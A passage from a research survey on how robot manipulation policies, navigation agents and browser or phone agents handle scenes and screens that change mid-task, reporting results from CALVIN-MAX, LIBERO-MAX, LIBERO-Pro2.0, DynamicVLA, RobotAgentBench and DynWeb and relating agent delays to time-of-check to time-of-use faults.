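A policy may finish the affected instruction but do worse on later ones because of the change. Apart from a small test in which a block moves and then returns, the changes to the scene and the view last until the chain ends. *CALVIN-MAX* therefore compared how often the Base and Mid runs completed the next instruction when both had completed the affected one. Every policy did worse after a change, with drops ranging from 5.0 points (Seer-Large, from 93.6% to 88.6%) to 16.8 points (UniVLA, from 89.0% to 72.2%).

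This drop could be an aftereffect of the interruption, or the changed world could be harder to work in. The Pre runs help distinguish these explanations. Where all three runs completed the affected instruction, success on the next one averaged 85.5% in Base, 78.0% in Pre and 77.5% in Mid, so the timing of the change hardly mattered. For physical changes, success was slightly lower in Mid than in Pre, by 2.2 points, perhaps because the interrupted robot leaves its arm or the objects in a less convenient place.

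After a policy completed its first task following a change, its odds of failure on later instructions stayed about 1.7 times as high. A benchmark that stops at that first completed task therefore misses part of the change's effect. These comparisons include only cases with that first success, so they don't measure the effect of a change on a whole chain of tasks.

### The camera test in LIBERO-MAX

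Zhang and colleagues had already made a similar comparison for one type of event, camera shifts. They ran each of the 1,000 cases for three policies with the original view, with the view changed from the first image (Reset), and with the same change made mid-task.

| Policy | Original view | Changed from the start | Changed mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
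| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the camera moved mid-task than when it had moved before they began, by 11.1 points for X-VLA, 4.0 for π0.5 and 3.8 for HiMem-WAM. X-VLA often could not approach the object from the new view. In 106 cases, it succeeded in the original view and after the mid-task shift but failed when the view had changed from the start. In 74 of those failures, its gripper never came within 18 centimetres of the object. For HiMem-WAM, this happened in only 2 of 59 such failures.

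The full camera shift is so hard for X-VLA that its timing can make little difference to the success rate. At half strength, X-VLA succeeded in 7.0% of Reset runs and 29.1% of mid-task runs. At quarter strength, it succeeded in 36.0% and 51.7%. Progress made before the change therefore also helps when the changed view is still usable.

This comparison isolates the effect of timing less cleanly than the one in *CALVIN-MAX*. In the Reset run, the robot responds to the changed camera from its first movement, so the run shares no actions with the others. By the time the camera shifts in the mid-task run, the two robots may have taken quite different paths. They also spend different amounts of time in the changed view and have different numbers of steps left. In a CALVIN chain, by contrast, all three runs reach the affected instruction with the same history.

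That advantage is limited because Pre and Mid also differ in their paths and remaining steps after the instruction begins. The first instruction in a chain has no earlier history to share, so the two designs are nearly the same there. The rewinding and queue tests therefore add at least as much as the shared history does. The two benchmarks give consistent results for X-VLA. Under a camera shift in CALVIN, it succeeded in 82.8% of Base runs, 49.4% of Pre runs and 63.8% of Mid runs.

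### How a queue delays the reaction

Action chunks delay a robot's reaction to changes. Suppose a policy predicts 16 movements from one image (its horizon, H) and carries out 10 of them before it looks again (its query interval, Q). The camera takes an image at step 0, and the arm starts on the first 10 movements. After three of them, a person moves the cup. The arm still makes the remaining seven movements, which are based on an image that shows the cup in its old place. The camera takes a new image at step 10, and the chunk computed from that image is the first that can account for the cup's new position.

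If the world changes after j of the Q movements, Q − j movements planned before the change remain. The model's computing time adds to the delay, whether the arm waits or continues with the old movements.

Zhang and colleagues counted how many movements planned before an event each policy still carried out after it. The median was two for π0.5, three for VLA-JEPA, four for OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, and seven for Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM. Shortening the query interval should reduce this number. To test whether it also improves success, they ran four policies at different intervals on the same 800 pairs. Each cell gives success without an event, then success with one.

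| Policy | Q = 2 | Q = 4 | Q = 8 | Q = 12 | Q = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 21.9% / 10.8% | 40.0% / 19.0% | 52.4% / 29.5% | 57.6% / 34.6% | 60.4% / 39.2% |
| π0.5 | 74.1% / 61.1% | 77.2% / 64.1% | 80.0% / 67.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GR00T N1.7 | 61.2% / 41.9% | 66.2% / 48.2% | 69.2% / 51.4% | 65.5% / 53.2% | 66.1% / 50.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 38.2% / 18.2% | 47.4% / 25.0% | 47.6% / 28.0% | 46.8% / 26.4% | 43.9% / 25.9% |

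An event lowered success by 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points in all 18 settings. Looking more often did not close the gap, and all four policies had their lowest success with an event at the shortest interval between looks. X-VLA's success after an event rose from 10.8% when it looked every 2 movements to 39.2% when it looked every 16.

X-VLA's smallest loss, 11.1 points, was at Q = 2, where it performed worst, so the size of the loss is a poor basis for choosing an interval. X-VLA succeeded in so few runs at Q = 2 that its success rate could not fall much. Its success rate with an event was only about half the rate without one at Q = 2, compared with about two thirds at Q = 16.

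The results for X-VLA and GR00T N1.7 do not isolate the effect of looking more often, because Zhang and colleagues changed the number of movements predicted along with the number carried out. At Q = 2, these policies also predicted only two movements at a time. The researchers did not retrain the policies to predict fewer movements, which may explain some of the decline. The number of predicted movements stayed fixed for Fast-WAM and π0.5, but both still did worst at Q = 2. One plausible reason is that a policy that replans constantly can switch between different ways of reaching the object, whereas a longer chunk commits it to one.

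Old queued movements cannot explain every mid-task failure either. In the camera test, policies failed 84 times after a mid-task shift on cases that the same policy had solved both in the original view and with the changed view from the start. π0.5 had 48 of these failures, HiMem-WAM had 34 and X-VLA had 2. The policy got a new image after the shift in all 84, and in 13 it carried out no old movements. Those 13 must have another cause, perhaps the arm's position at the time of the shift. Old movements may have contributed to the other 71. The policy may also have solved some of the 84 cases by luck in the earlier runs.

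### Methods that try to react faster

Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat the delay itself as the main problem in *DynamicVLA*, which studies objects that roll or slide while the robot tries to pick them up and place them. Their model needs 0.226 seconds to compute a chunk, so the first movements in each new chunk are meant for moments that have already passed. An object moving at half a metre per second travels about 11 centimetres during that delay.

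DynamicVLA deals with the delay in three ways. The model is small, with 0.4 billion parameters and an image encoder chosen for speed. It starts computing the next chunk as soon as it has finished the last one, while the arm keeps moving, and newer movements replace older ones planned for the same moment. It also discards the outdated beginning of each chunk. If the model starts from an image taken at step t and needs m steps to compute, the robot skips the movements for steps t to t + m − 1 and begins with the one for step t + m. In the tests, each chunk contained 20 movements covering 0.8 seconds, and m was about 6.

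On the simulated benchmark that Xie and colleagues built for this purpose, DynamicVLA succeeded in 47.06% of 1,800 trials. The best of nine other methods, all trained further on the same data, reached 13.61%. Switching parts of the system off showed how much the timing contributed:

| Version of DynamicVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Waits between chunks, keeps outdated movements | 30.27% |
| Waits between chunks, discards outdated movements | 36.11% |
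| Computes continuously, keeps outdated movements | 39.72% |
| Computes continuously, discards outdated movements | 47.06% |

The two timing techniques together added almost 17 points. But even without them, DynamicVLA scored more than twice as high as the best competitor, so about half of its lead comes from something else, such as the model's design or training.

Replacing the fast image encoder with a slower one raised the computing time to 0.523 seconds and cut success to 28.89%. Another test suggests that success fell because the robot ran out of valid movements before the next chunk was ready. When Xie and colleagues added an artificial delay, the robot acted on slightly older images, but success stayed the same as long as the usable part of each chunk lasted until the next one arrived. This requires a chunk at least twice as long as the computing delay. A chunk of 20 movements leaves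 some slack with a delay of 6 steps, but is too short for the slower encoder's delay of about 13 steps.

*Real-time chunking*, which Black, Galliker and Levine introduced in 2025, also computes the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. It makes the new chunk continue smoothly from the movements under way, which avoids a pause or jerk between chunks. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, it reached 11.22% success on moving objects. They also trained a version of their own policy to use it in place of the rule that discards outdated movements. The motion became slightly smoother, but success was 39.83%, against 39.72% for simply switching to the newest chunk, since smoothing the transition does not correct outdated movements. These tests come from a competitor and cover one benchmark, so they provide little evidence about tasks with nearly still objects, where smoothness may matter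 more.

Adaptive action chunking, which Liang and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, changes the chunk length as the robot works. Zhang and colleagues cite it as showing that no fixed chunk length is best for every task. This agrees with their own tests, in which the best interval differed between policies. An adaptive method could use long chunks for a steady reach and short ones near a moving object. It is unclear whether this would reduce the losses in LIBERO-MAX, since every fixed interval in those tests left a large gap.

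Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments*, instead blame poor results with moving objects on a lack of suitable training data and on policies that look at only one image at a time. A single image shows where an object is but not where it is heading, and looking more often doesn't reveal this if the policy still considers each image on its own.

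The DOMINO benchmark has 35 tasks at three levels, in which objects move at constant speed, along a smooth curve, or along a path that changes abruptly once or twice. In one task with a bottle, π0.5 trained on still objects succeeded in 92% of runs when the bottle was still, but in only 12% when it moved at a constant speed of up to 10 centimetres per second. After further training on moving objects, its success rate with the moving bottle rose to 52%. The model had not become any faster, so training data alone accounts for much of the recovery in this task.

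Fang and colleagues also propose a model, PUMA. PUMA receives optical flow, which records how each part of the image has moved between earlier frames. During training, it also learns to predict features of the target object in future frames. It does not need to make these predictions when the robot runs, so they add no delay. PUMA raised success by 6.3 points over the other models. In most of their experiments, objects move at constant speed, which is the easiest motion to anticipate. Fang and colleagues expect the abrupt level to depend more on frequent feedback.

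### Why moving objects are different

If the cup moves once and then stays put, only the observation taken before the move is stale, and every later image is accurate. A robot that reacts seven movements late has usually lost only those seven movements and has hundreds left. Success depends on whether the policy can finish from its current position in the changed scene, and looking a moment earlier does little to help with that.

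When an object is rolling, each observation starts to go out of date as soon as the camera takes it. The error grows with the delay and returns after every look. The object may also roll out of reach for good, and the robot then can't grasp it. Aligning the policy's movements with the present moment and predicting where the object will be both help, even if the rest of the policy stays the same.

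The detailed results for DynamicVLA fit this account. When objects moved in ways that differed from the training data, it succeeded in 65.0% of trials, against 21.0% for the best other method. Under external disturbances such as pushes, collisions and sensor noise, it succeeded in 26.5%, against 20.0%. Fast, well-timed reactions brought the smallest gain under these disturbances, which are closer to the events in LIBERO-MAX.

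The explanation is still an inference from separate experiments. The benchmarks use different robots, training data and policies, and none of these studies tested one policy at different query intervals on both single interruptions and moving objects. Zhang and colleagues also measured query intervals in movements, while DynamicVLA measured delays in real time. A robot whose model takes half a second to respond could therefore perform worse after a single interruption than the query-interval tests suggest, especially if the arm keeps moving towards a person's hand.

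## How do robots cope with flickering light, objects moved by hand and people passing through?

When the light flickers over a shelf, a robot reaching for a bottle can carry on, because the bottle has not moved. When a person walks across its path, the robot should stop and wait, because the path will be clear again in a few seconds. When someone moves the bottle, the robot has to look again and plan a new reach, because neither carrying on nor waiting will work.

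Replanning can make things worse if a robot does it while the light is flickering, because it replaces a good action with one chosen from a dark image. For much the same reason, X-VLA did worse in the *CALVIN-MAX* tests when it had to discard its queued movements while its view was corrupted.

When something changes, a robot usually can't tell how long the change will last. A hand near a bottle may be about to take it away or may be reaching for something else.

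### Events that end and events that stay

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) is a simulated benchmark that tests 17 robot policies on eight tabletop tasks, with 20 types of event that can occur during a task. Each event begins in a particular phase, such as approach, grasp, transport or placement, and has a defined lifetime. For instance, a lighting change ends after a set time, whereas a target that moves before the grasp normally stays in its new place. The benchmark compares average success rates instead of matched pairs of runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

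Averaged over all the events, success fell by 16.7 percentage points for LingBot-VA, the most robust policy, and by 32.5 for OpenVLA-OFT, the least robust. The mean drop was 26.5 points. These averages combine temporary events with lasting ones. The table shows success rates in per cent for each kind separately, for the five policies that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also used in its follow-up tests. Anchor-Align is a policy designed for robustness.

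| Event | Lifetime | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | Fast-WAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | – | 97.1 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Lighting or exposure changes | ends | 94.2 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 94.9 | 97.5 |
| Something blocks the view of the target | ends | 95.8 | 92.9 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 95.8 |
| A camera drops out | ends | 56.7 | 65.8 | 39.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Frames drop, repeat or freeze | ends | 87.9 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 96.0 | 91.7 |
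| Images or actions arrive late | ends | 79.6 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| The robot replays an old action chunk | ends | 91.7 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 93.4 | 92.5 |
| Irrelevant objects move | stays | 95.3 | 97.4 | 79.8 | 94.1 | 97.4 |
| The receptacle moves | stays | 24.3 | 76.9 | 38.2 | 17.3 | 26.9 |
| The target moves | stays | 5.4 | 50.4 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 21.7 |

A passing change in lighting did little harm. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the published results for all 17 policies are within 6 points of their undisturbed success rates. But this doesn't show that the policies handle *passing* changes well, since a lasting change in lighting lowered success by a median of only 1 point in LIBERO-MAX.

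How long an event lasts does not reliably predict how much harm it does. Moving irrelevant objects and leaving them in their new positions barely affected four of the five policies, while a temporary camera failure lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 40 points. Moving the target did far more harm, and even LingBot-VA, which coped best, succeeded in only 52.5% of those runs.

Briefly replaying an old action chunk, which deliberately makes the robot carry out stale actions, lowered these five policies' scores by between 0.5 and 5.4 points. This fits the evidence from LIBERO-MAX that a few outdated movements explain only part of a policy's drop in performance. If the target is still in place when the replay ends, the policy can correct its course.

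An event can also hurt a robot's performance after it has ended. In one test, the program briefly takes over the arm, moves it without touching anything and hands control back with the arm in a different position. π0.5 still succeeded in 92.9% of these runs, but X-VLA's success rate fell from 95.0% to about 26%.

The obstacle results in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* support the earlier caution about LIBERO-MAX, where an obstacle lowered scores by a median of only 4 points. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* places the obstacle on the route the robot is about to take with the object, and leaves another route open. Sixteen of the 17 policies succeeded in fewer than a quarter of these runs. The exception, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 92.5%, but in only about 1% when the object dropped on the way. Depending on the task, some of the obstacles may go away again. Waiting should help in those cases, but the results do not separate them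 from the rest.

### When old images beat new ones

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested what happens if a policy doesn't receive new images during an event. The "live" condition provides new images as usual, while the "freeze" condition repeats the last image from before the event for about an eighth of the time the policy normally needs for the task. Each cell gives success with live images, then with the frozen image.

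| Event | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | Fast-WAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 97.1 / 48.1 | 93.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 74.4 | 97.8 / 91.9 | 97.5 / 91.9 |
| Lighting changes | 94.2 / 48.1 | 92.1 / 86.3 | 90.8 / 73.1 | 94.9 / 90.0 | 97.5 / 92.5 |
| Camera drops out | 56.7 / 41.3 | 65.8 / 83.8 | 39.2 / 57.5 | 89.7 / 90.6 | 80.8 / 90.0 |
| Camera moves | 38.3 / 21.3 | 16.3 / 38.8 | 12.1 / 19.4 | 16.6 / 30.6 | 75.8 / 85.6 |
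| Object drops on the way | 18.3 / 1.3 | 65.3 / 19.4 | 21.9 / 12.5 | 38.2 / 19.4 | 32.5 / 3.8 |

When a camera dropped out, four of the five policies did at least as well with the old image frozen as with new ones, and π0.5 did 18 points better. With the image frozen, π0.5 succeeded about as often with the dropout (83.8%) as without it (85.6%). Most of the harm therefore seems to come from acting on the faulty images.

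When the object dropped, by contrast, all five policies did much worse with the old image, which still showed the object in the gripper. When the lighting changed, every policy did better with new images, presumably because the images were still usable and showed how far the arm had moved.

Even without a disturbance, freezing the image lowered success by 6 to 17 points for four policies and halved it for OpenVLA-OFT. A robot should therefore ignore its camera only when it has good reason to distrust the image. The test does not show how a robot could recognize when it has such a reason, because the experimenters chose when to freeze the image.

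In another test, the robot paused after the event. Compared with carrying on, pausing raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four policies and lowered it by 15.7 points for OpenVLA-OFT. The detailed results are hard to believe, which weakens the case for waiting. When the target was moved, pausing raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 21.7% to 98.1%, although a pause cannot put the target back. Each policy also has exactly the same success rate after a pause for eight different events, from camera motion to lost commands. The events may have had no effect in the paused runs, or they may have been undone by the time the robot resumed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not state how long the pause lasted.

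Looking more often gave mixed results, as it did in LIBERO-MAX. Across five policies and five events, most of which alter the scene, average success was 21.6% when the robot carried out a whole chunk of planned actions before looking again, 24.1% when it carried out half and 19.2% when it carried out an eighth.

Extra training helped more, at least with obstacles. The researchers trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations with disturbances and 800 without, then tested it on tasks left out of this training. Its success rate with obstacles rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, averaged over obstacles present from the start and obstacles that appeared during the task. With moved targets it rose only from 61.9% to 68.8%, and with changed camera positions from 8.1% to 20.8%. The obstacle failures apparently came more from missing training examples than from slow reactions.

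### A human hand and a flickering shelf light

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) places a two-armed robot on wheels in a simulated home and includes six tasks with disturbances. It simulates a visible human hand that moves objects, rather than letting them jump to a new place.

In one task, the robot has to pick up a product from a shelf while the light switches between its normal level and a quarter of it every two to three seconds. Nothing on the shelf moves, and the robot must lift the product and hold it steady for three seconds. In another task, the robot reaches for a bag of coffee beans, and a person moves the bag elsewhere on the counter before the gripper arrives. The robot then has to find the bag, pour the beans into a coffee machine and put the bag back upright.

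In other tasks, the hand moves a product along the shelf, pushes the coffee machine while the robot is pouring, or moves the bag and then the machine. In the last task, the lighting changes, with side light and brief flashes, while the robot operates the machine's button. Two of the six tasks involve temporary changes in light, while in the other four the object stays where the hand put it.

Mao and colleagues tested 18 systems, with 30 runs per task. Eleven were VLAs or WAMs working alone. The other seven used a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) to control the robot or direct a VLA. The scores are averages over all six tasks and include partial credit for partly completed tasks.

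| System | Score |
|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5, a VLA, alone | 44.2 |
| Xiaomi Robotics-1, a VLA, alone | 21.6 |
| Nine other VLAs and WAMs, each alone | 2.4 to 10.2 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra, writing control programs | 27.1 |
| Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Argon, writing control programs | 25.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5, writing control programs | 17.1 |
| Codex, after ten rounds of improving its own tools | 46.5 |
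| Codex giving instructions to InternVLA-A1.5 | 44.8 |
| Codex checking and correcting InternVLA-A1.5's actions | 45.4 |
| Codex combining its own programs with InternVLA-A1.5 | 50.8 |

InternVLA-A1.5 was the only VLA to do better than every coding agent that relied only on its own programs without the ten rounds of improvement. One possible reason is that a VLA gets new images after every few movements, whereas a single command from a coding agent can run for up to 30 seconds of simulated time. In that time, the shelf light can switch ten times or more, and a hand can easily move the bag. But frequent images are not enough, since most of the other VLAs scored below 11.

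These scores do not show how much a disturbance lowers performance, because the six tasks have no undisturbed version. InternVLA-A1.5 even scored higher on them than on the benchmark's ordinary manipulation tasks (44.2 against 11.3), probably because many of the ordinary tasks are longer. Mao and colleagues also do not give separate scores for the flickering light and the moved bag, so readers cannot tell whether a system handled one better than the other.

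The simulation may also make the tasks easier for slow agents. At least one of its measures counts only simulated time, not the time spent waiting for the coding agent's model. This suggests that the scene stands still while the agent thinks, whereas a real hand would keep moving. On a matched set of tasks, Codex scored 26.8 in simulation and 24.0 on a physical robot, while InternVLA-A1.5 fell from 42.7 to 30.0. Real scenes differ from simulated ones in many other ways, so thinking time is only one possible cause of the lower scores.

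The task in which both the bag and the machine move also tests whether a robot can recover twice. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has a comparable case that combines a moved receptacle with a dropped object. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of runs when only the receptacle moved and 65.3% when only the object was dropped. With both events, it succeeded in 22.9% of runs, compared with the roughly half expected if the two failures were independent. None of the other four policies exceeded 1.3% with both events.

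### A block moved and put back

The most direct test of overreaction is to change something and then undo it. *CALVIN-MAX* includes such a control, in which a block moves and returns to its place a few steps later. A policy that keeps its original aim is still reaching for the right spot when the block returns, while one that follows the block to its temporary position has to change its aim again.

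Comparing these runs with undisturbed ones would show how much harm an unnecessary revision does. However, the control is a small exploratory set outside the benchmark's 7,828 main cases and is not counted in the headline results.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* offers a rougher comparison for blocked views. An object either hides the target throughout the task or appears partway through and later goes away. Averaged over the task groups, X-VLA succeeded in 53% of runs with the lasting obstruction and 95% with the temporary one. π0.5 succeeded in 77% and 93%, while Cosmos Policy did about equally well with both. But the difference can't be attributed to duration alone, because the lasting obstruction also begins earlier, and the rewinding test in *CALVIN-MAX* showed that a policy benefits from having made progress before its view deteriorates.

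There is much less evidence on passing changes than on lasting ones. *LIBERO-MAX* and *CALVIN-MAX* both tested lasting changes with matched runs, on more than a thousand cases per policy. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested passing events on eight tasks, without matched runs, and Mao and colleagues don't report separate scores for their two lighting tasks. A good test would start the same change at the same moment and vary only how long it lasts.

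### People crossing a robot's path

People are the most common passing obstacle for a robot moving through a building. Errors involving them are also harder to undo, because any collision has already happened by the time the person has walked on.

Much of the recent work uses vision-and-language navigation, in which a simulated robot follows a written route through a building. *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) added moving people to this task and changed the scoring so that a run succeeds only if the robot completes the route without a collision. *HA-VLN 2.0* (2025) extends the benchmark to several people who move and interact. It places their activities around important points on the route, so the robot has to pass close to them. Its instructions can also mention these people. For example, one instruction describes a route through a lounge where a person paces while talking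 on the phone.

*HA-VLN 2.0* measures how often collisions happen separately from how many runs they affect. The total collision rate counts collisions within 1 metre of a person. The collision rate is the share of runs with at least one collision, adjusted for how many of the instructions involve people. A robot that bumps into the same person ten times raises the first measure much more than the second.

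The newest results on this benchmark come from *HCSG* (2026), a navigation agent that tries to recognize what people are doing and predict where they will move. In buildings not seen in training, its collision rate was 0.36, compared with about 0.55 for BEVBert and 0.58 for ETPNav, two earlier agents that do not model people explicitly (calculated from the reported reductions of 34.5% and 37.9%). Its success rate was higher than BEVBert's, but still only 0.24.

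Predicting movement probably matters more with people than with a cup that someone moves once. A pacing person leaves the path and comes back, so a robot that sets off as soon as the way is clear may meet the same person again. Stopping whenever someone is near avoids this, but the robot may then never finish its route. The *HCSG* results suggest that an agent can reduce collisions without succeeding less often.

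These figures compare different agents in buildings with people, so they do not measure how much the people lower the success rate. Measuring that would require running the same agent on the same routes without people. A success rate of 0.24 may be low because of the people, because the routes are hard to follow, or both.

A simulator can also let a robot bump into things without lowering its success rate. In many navigation tests, a robot that hits an obstacle slides along it and continues. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) compared this rule with one that blocks the robot from moving forward, and tested a simple guard that intervenes to prevent collisions. With sliding, the guard left the success rate unchanged, although the share of successes without a collision rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. With blocking, the guard raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 points across five agents. These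 tests covered collisions in general, not only those with people.

Physical trials near people are few and small. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) tested a real robot in situations such as a person approaching head-on or crossing at an intersection, and reported collisions and successes per 10 trials. It counted a collision whenever the person had to give way, even if the robot reached its goal. This is a sensible measure because people often step aside, which can make a robot look successful when it hasn't reacted at all. The comparison left out navigation in crowds because every model tested, including the paper's own, did worse there.

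## What goes wrong when a page or screen changes while the agent is thinking?

In the Forbes example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent chooses the right link, but an advertisement loads over it before the click arrives, so the agent ends up on the advertiser's page. The agent had read the page correctly, and nobody was trying to mislead it.

A person would usually see the advertisement appear and stop before clicking. The agent has only its earlier capture of the page, so it cannot detect the advertisement until after it clicks.

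The same thing happens on phones. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Android agent that is about to send a message when a call comes in. The call screen replaces the messaging app, and the tap meant for the send button answers the call. The agent can't undo this the way it can leave an advertiser's page by going back.

### An old fault in file systems

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, then acts on the result after the condition may have changed. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the idea to two computer security research projects in the 1970s.

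Their main example is a Unix program that can write to any file but should write only where the person running it could. The program checks whether that person may write to the file with a certain name and, if so, opens the file with that name and writes to it. Between the check and the opening, another process can make the name point to a different file, such as the system's password file, so the program writes to a file it never checked.

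Bishop and Dilger call this a binding flaw, because the program wrongly assumes that a name stays bound to the same object. Someone can exploit the flaw only if there is an interval between the check and the use, and an untrusted user can change what the name refers to during that interval. If only trusted users can alter the directory, the interval does no harm.

Both conditions usually hold for an agent on a web page, because the model needs time to compute and the page's scripts, timers and network responses can change the page in the meantime. The main difference from file operations is that the interval is longer. Two consecutive file operations normally occur within a tiny fraction of a second, so an attacker has to time the switch carefully. A screen agent takes seconds, long enough for ordinary changes to happen by accident.

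Jiang and colleagues' test for browser agents also depends on binding. They count a fault when the page has changed and the same action now refers to a different target, as on the Forbes page. The second condition alone would be enough, because the same action on an unchanged page always refers to the same target.

This test covers a single look followed by a single action. Agents that work with files or databases can make the same mistake when they read a record and update it several steps later without checking whether someone else has edited it.

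### How long the gap lasts

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* reports a mean gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a real desktop inside a virtual machine. The gap ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds. The tasks included managing files, running terminal commands and using a browser.

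With only ten tasks, the true mean could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3.9 and 9.1 seconds, even if they were a random selection of desktop tasks. The gap also depends on the task. The same model averaged 4.06 seconds in later tests on a simple checkout page. Another model, Qwen3.6-plus, once took 35.2 seconds.

Qian and colleagues measured five open-source Android agents on three tasks each. The table gives the range of each agent's three task averages, each based on ten trials.

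| Android agent | Average gap, lowest to highest task |
|---|---|
| AutoGLM | 4.18 to 5.18 s |
| mobiagent | 5.50 to 5.58 s |
| mobile-use | 9.90 to 11.19 s |
| Droidrun | 10.95 to 11.98 s |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96 to 15.43 s |

Because these are averages, individual gaps may have been shorter than 4.18 seconds or longer than 15.43. The averages differ much more between agents than between tasks. AutoGLM ran on its own 9-billion-parameter model, which may help explain its speed. The researchers used the model qwen3-vl-plus for every agent that allowed a choice, so some of the remaining difference between agents probably comes from how they are built.

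Jiang and colleagues estimated a gap of 10 to 15 seconds in their browser set-up. These measurements are of the same order of magnitude, but they don't predict the gap for newer models, because faster computation shortens it and longer reasoning before each click lengthens it.

### What a gap of 6.5 seconds could mean for a task

A short calculation shows how such gaps can add up. Suppose that changes which would spoil the agent's next action arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance that at least one of them arrives during a gap of Δ seconds is

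P = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

If one such change happens per minute, λ = 1/60. With the mean desktop gap of 6.51 seconds, P = 1 − exp(−6.51/60), or about 10% for each action. Over twenty actions, the agent spends a total of about 130 seconds between looking and acting, and the chance of at least one spoiled action is 1 − exp(−130.2/60), or about 89%. The next table repeats the calculation for the shortest and longest desktop gaps and for an imaginary agent that needs only one second.

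| Gap | Chance per action | Chance over twenty actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.7% | 28% |
| 3.18 s | 5.2% | 65% |
| 6.51 s | 10% | 89% |
| 13.23 s | 20% | 99% |

The rate of one change per minute is an assumption. On a quiet page where such a change comes once an hour, the chance over twenty actions at the mean gap drops below 4%. On a busy page, the chance could be higher than in the table.

Real changes don't arrive entirely at random. Many pages change most in the first seconds after they open, as late advertisements and images load, which is often just after an agent has taken its first screenshot. Other changes follow a timer. If a carousel of promotions turns every ten seconds and the agent looks at a random moment, the carousel will turn during 65% of 6.51-second gaps between looking and acting.

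One spoiled action doesn't always ruin a task, either. After a wrong click, the agent sees the page it has landed on and may find its way back. The calculation gives the chance that the agent will need to recover, but doesn't include how often it succeeds.

### What DynWeb tested

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynWeb, to test whether agents make this mistake. It has nine constructed pages that change on a fixed schedule, and they added tasks on five real websites. The changes fall into three types.

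Layout changes alter what is on the page or where it is. On one constructed page, a subscription pop-up covers the link to an article the agent should summarize. On another, a carousel replaces advertisement A, which the agent should open, with advertisement B. On a third, an advertisement loads late, pushes down the item the agent should buy, and takes its place. The real examples are the rotating promotions on the eBay and Amazon homepages.

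Data changes alter a value without changing the layout. For example, the agent has to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is computing. Other examples are an auction bid that passes the agent's limit, a rising share price that falls sharply, and an item that sells out. On real websites, the agents had to report the price of Apple shares on Yahoo Finance and of Bitcoin on CoinMarketCap, and fill in a cell in Google Sheets while other people were editing the document.

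Expiring states make a step invalid after a time limit. The agent must log in with a one-time password or solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated programs) before a countdown ends. If it is too slow, it gets a new code or puzzle and may be too slow again.

An agent fails a task if it meets a fixed criterion, such as buying the ticket at $700. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents from around the end of 2025. The table gives the number of failures across all combinations of agent and task, calculated from their results.

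| Agents | What they read | How they click | Layout changes | Data changes | Expiring states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer-use-demo, openai-cua-sample-app, Cua, UI-TARS-desktop, Bytebot, Agent-S | Screenshots | Coordinates | 30 of 30 | 42 of 42 | 12 of 12 |
| Midscene | DOM and screenshots | Coordinates | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| WebVoyager, Browser-Use | DOM and screenshots | Element references | 0 of 10 | 14 of 14 | 4 of 4 |
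| Agent-E | DOM | Element references | 0 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| All ten | | | 35 of 50 (70%) | 70 of 70 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Seven of the ten agents failed every task with a layout change, and the other three failed none. All ten failed every task with a data change or an expiring state.

In these percentages, each combination of agent and task counts once, as a pass or a failure, so 70% means that seven agents in ten were vulnerable to layout changes, not that an agent clicks the wrong thing 70% of the time when a layout changes. The constructed pages also change while the agent is planning, whereas an ordinary page may change before the agent looks or after it has clicked.

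Some of the tasks are almost impossible for the agent to get right. On the ticket page, the screen after the buy button doesn't show the new price, so even a careful agent can't catch the error before paying. Real checkout pages often show the total again. Apple share and Bitcoin prices change every few seconds, so an agent that takes ten seconds to answer will almost certainly report an old price, though a person reading the price aloud would also be slightly late.

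The results for expiring states depend on the time limit. An agent fails if it takes longer than the code lasts, so these failures don't apply to codes that stay valid for several minutes. Su and colleagues' validity test fits these cases better than the binding test, because the agent types the same code into the same field but the website no longer accepts it.

DynWeb is therefore good evidence that the fault is common across agents with different designs, but weak evidence of how often users will meet it. It also records only whether the agent made the mistake, not how much harm followed, which can range from a few seconds lost opening the wrong promotion on Amazon to a ticket bought for $100 over the limit.

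### Why coordinates and element references fail differently

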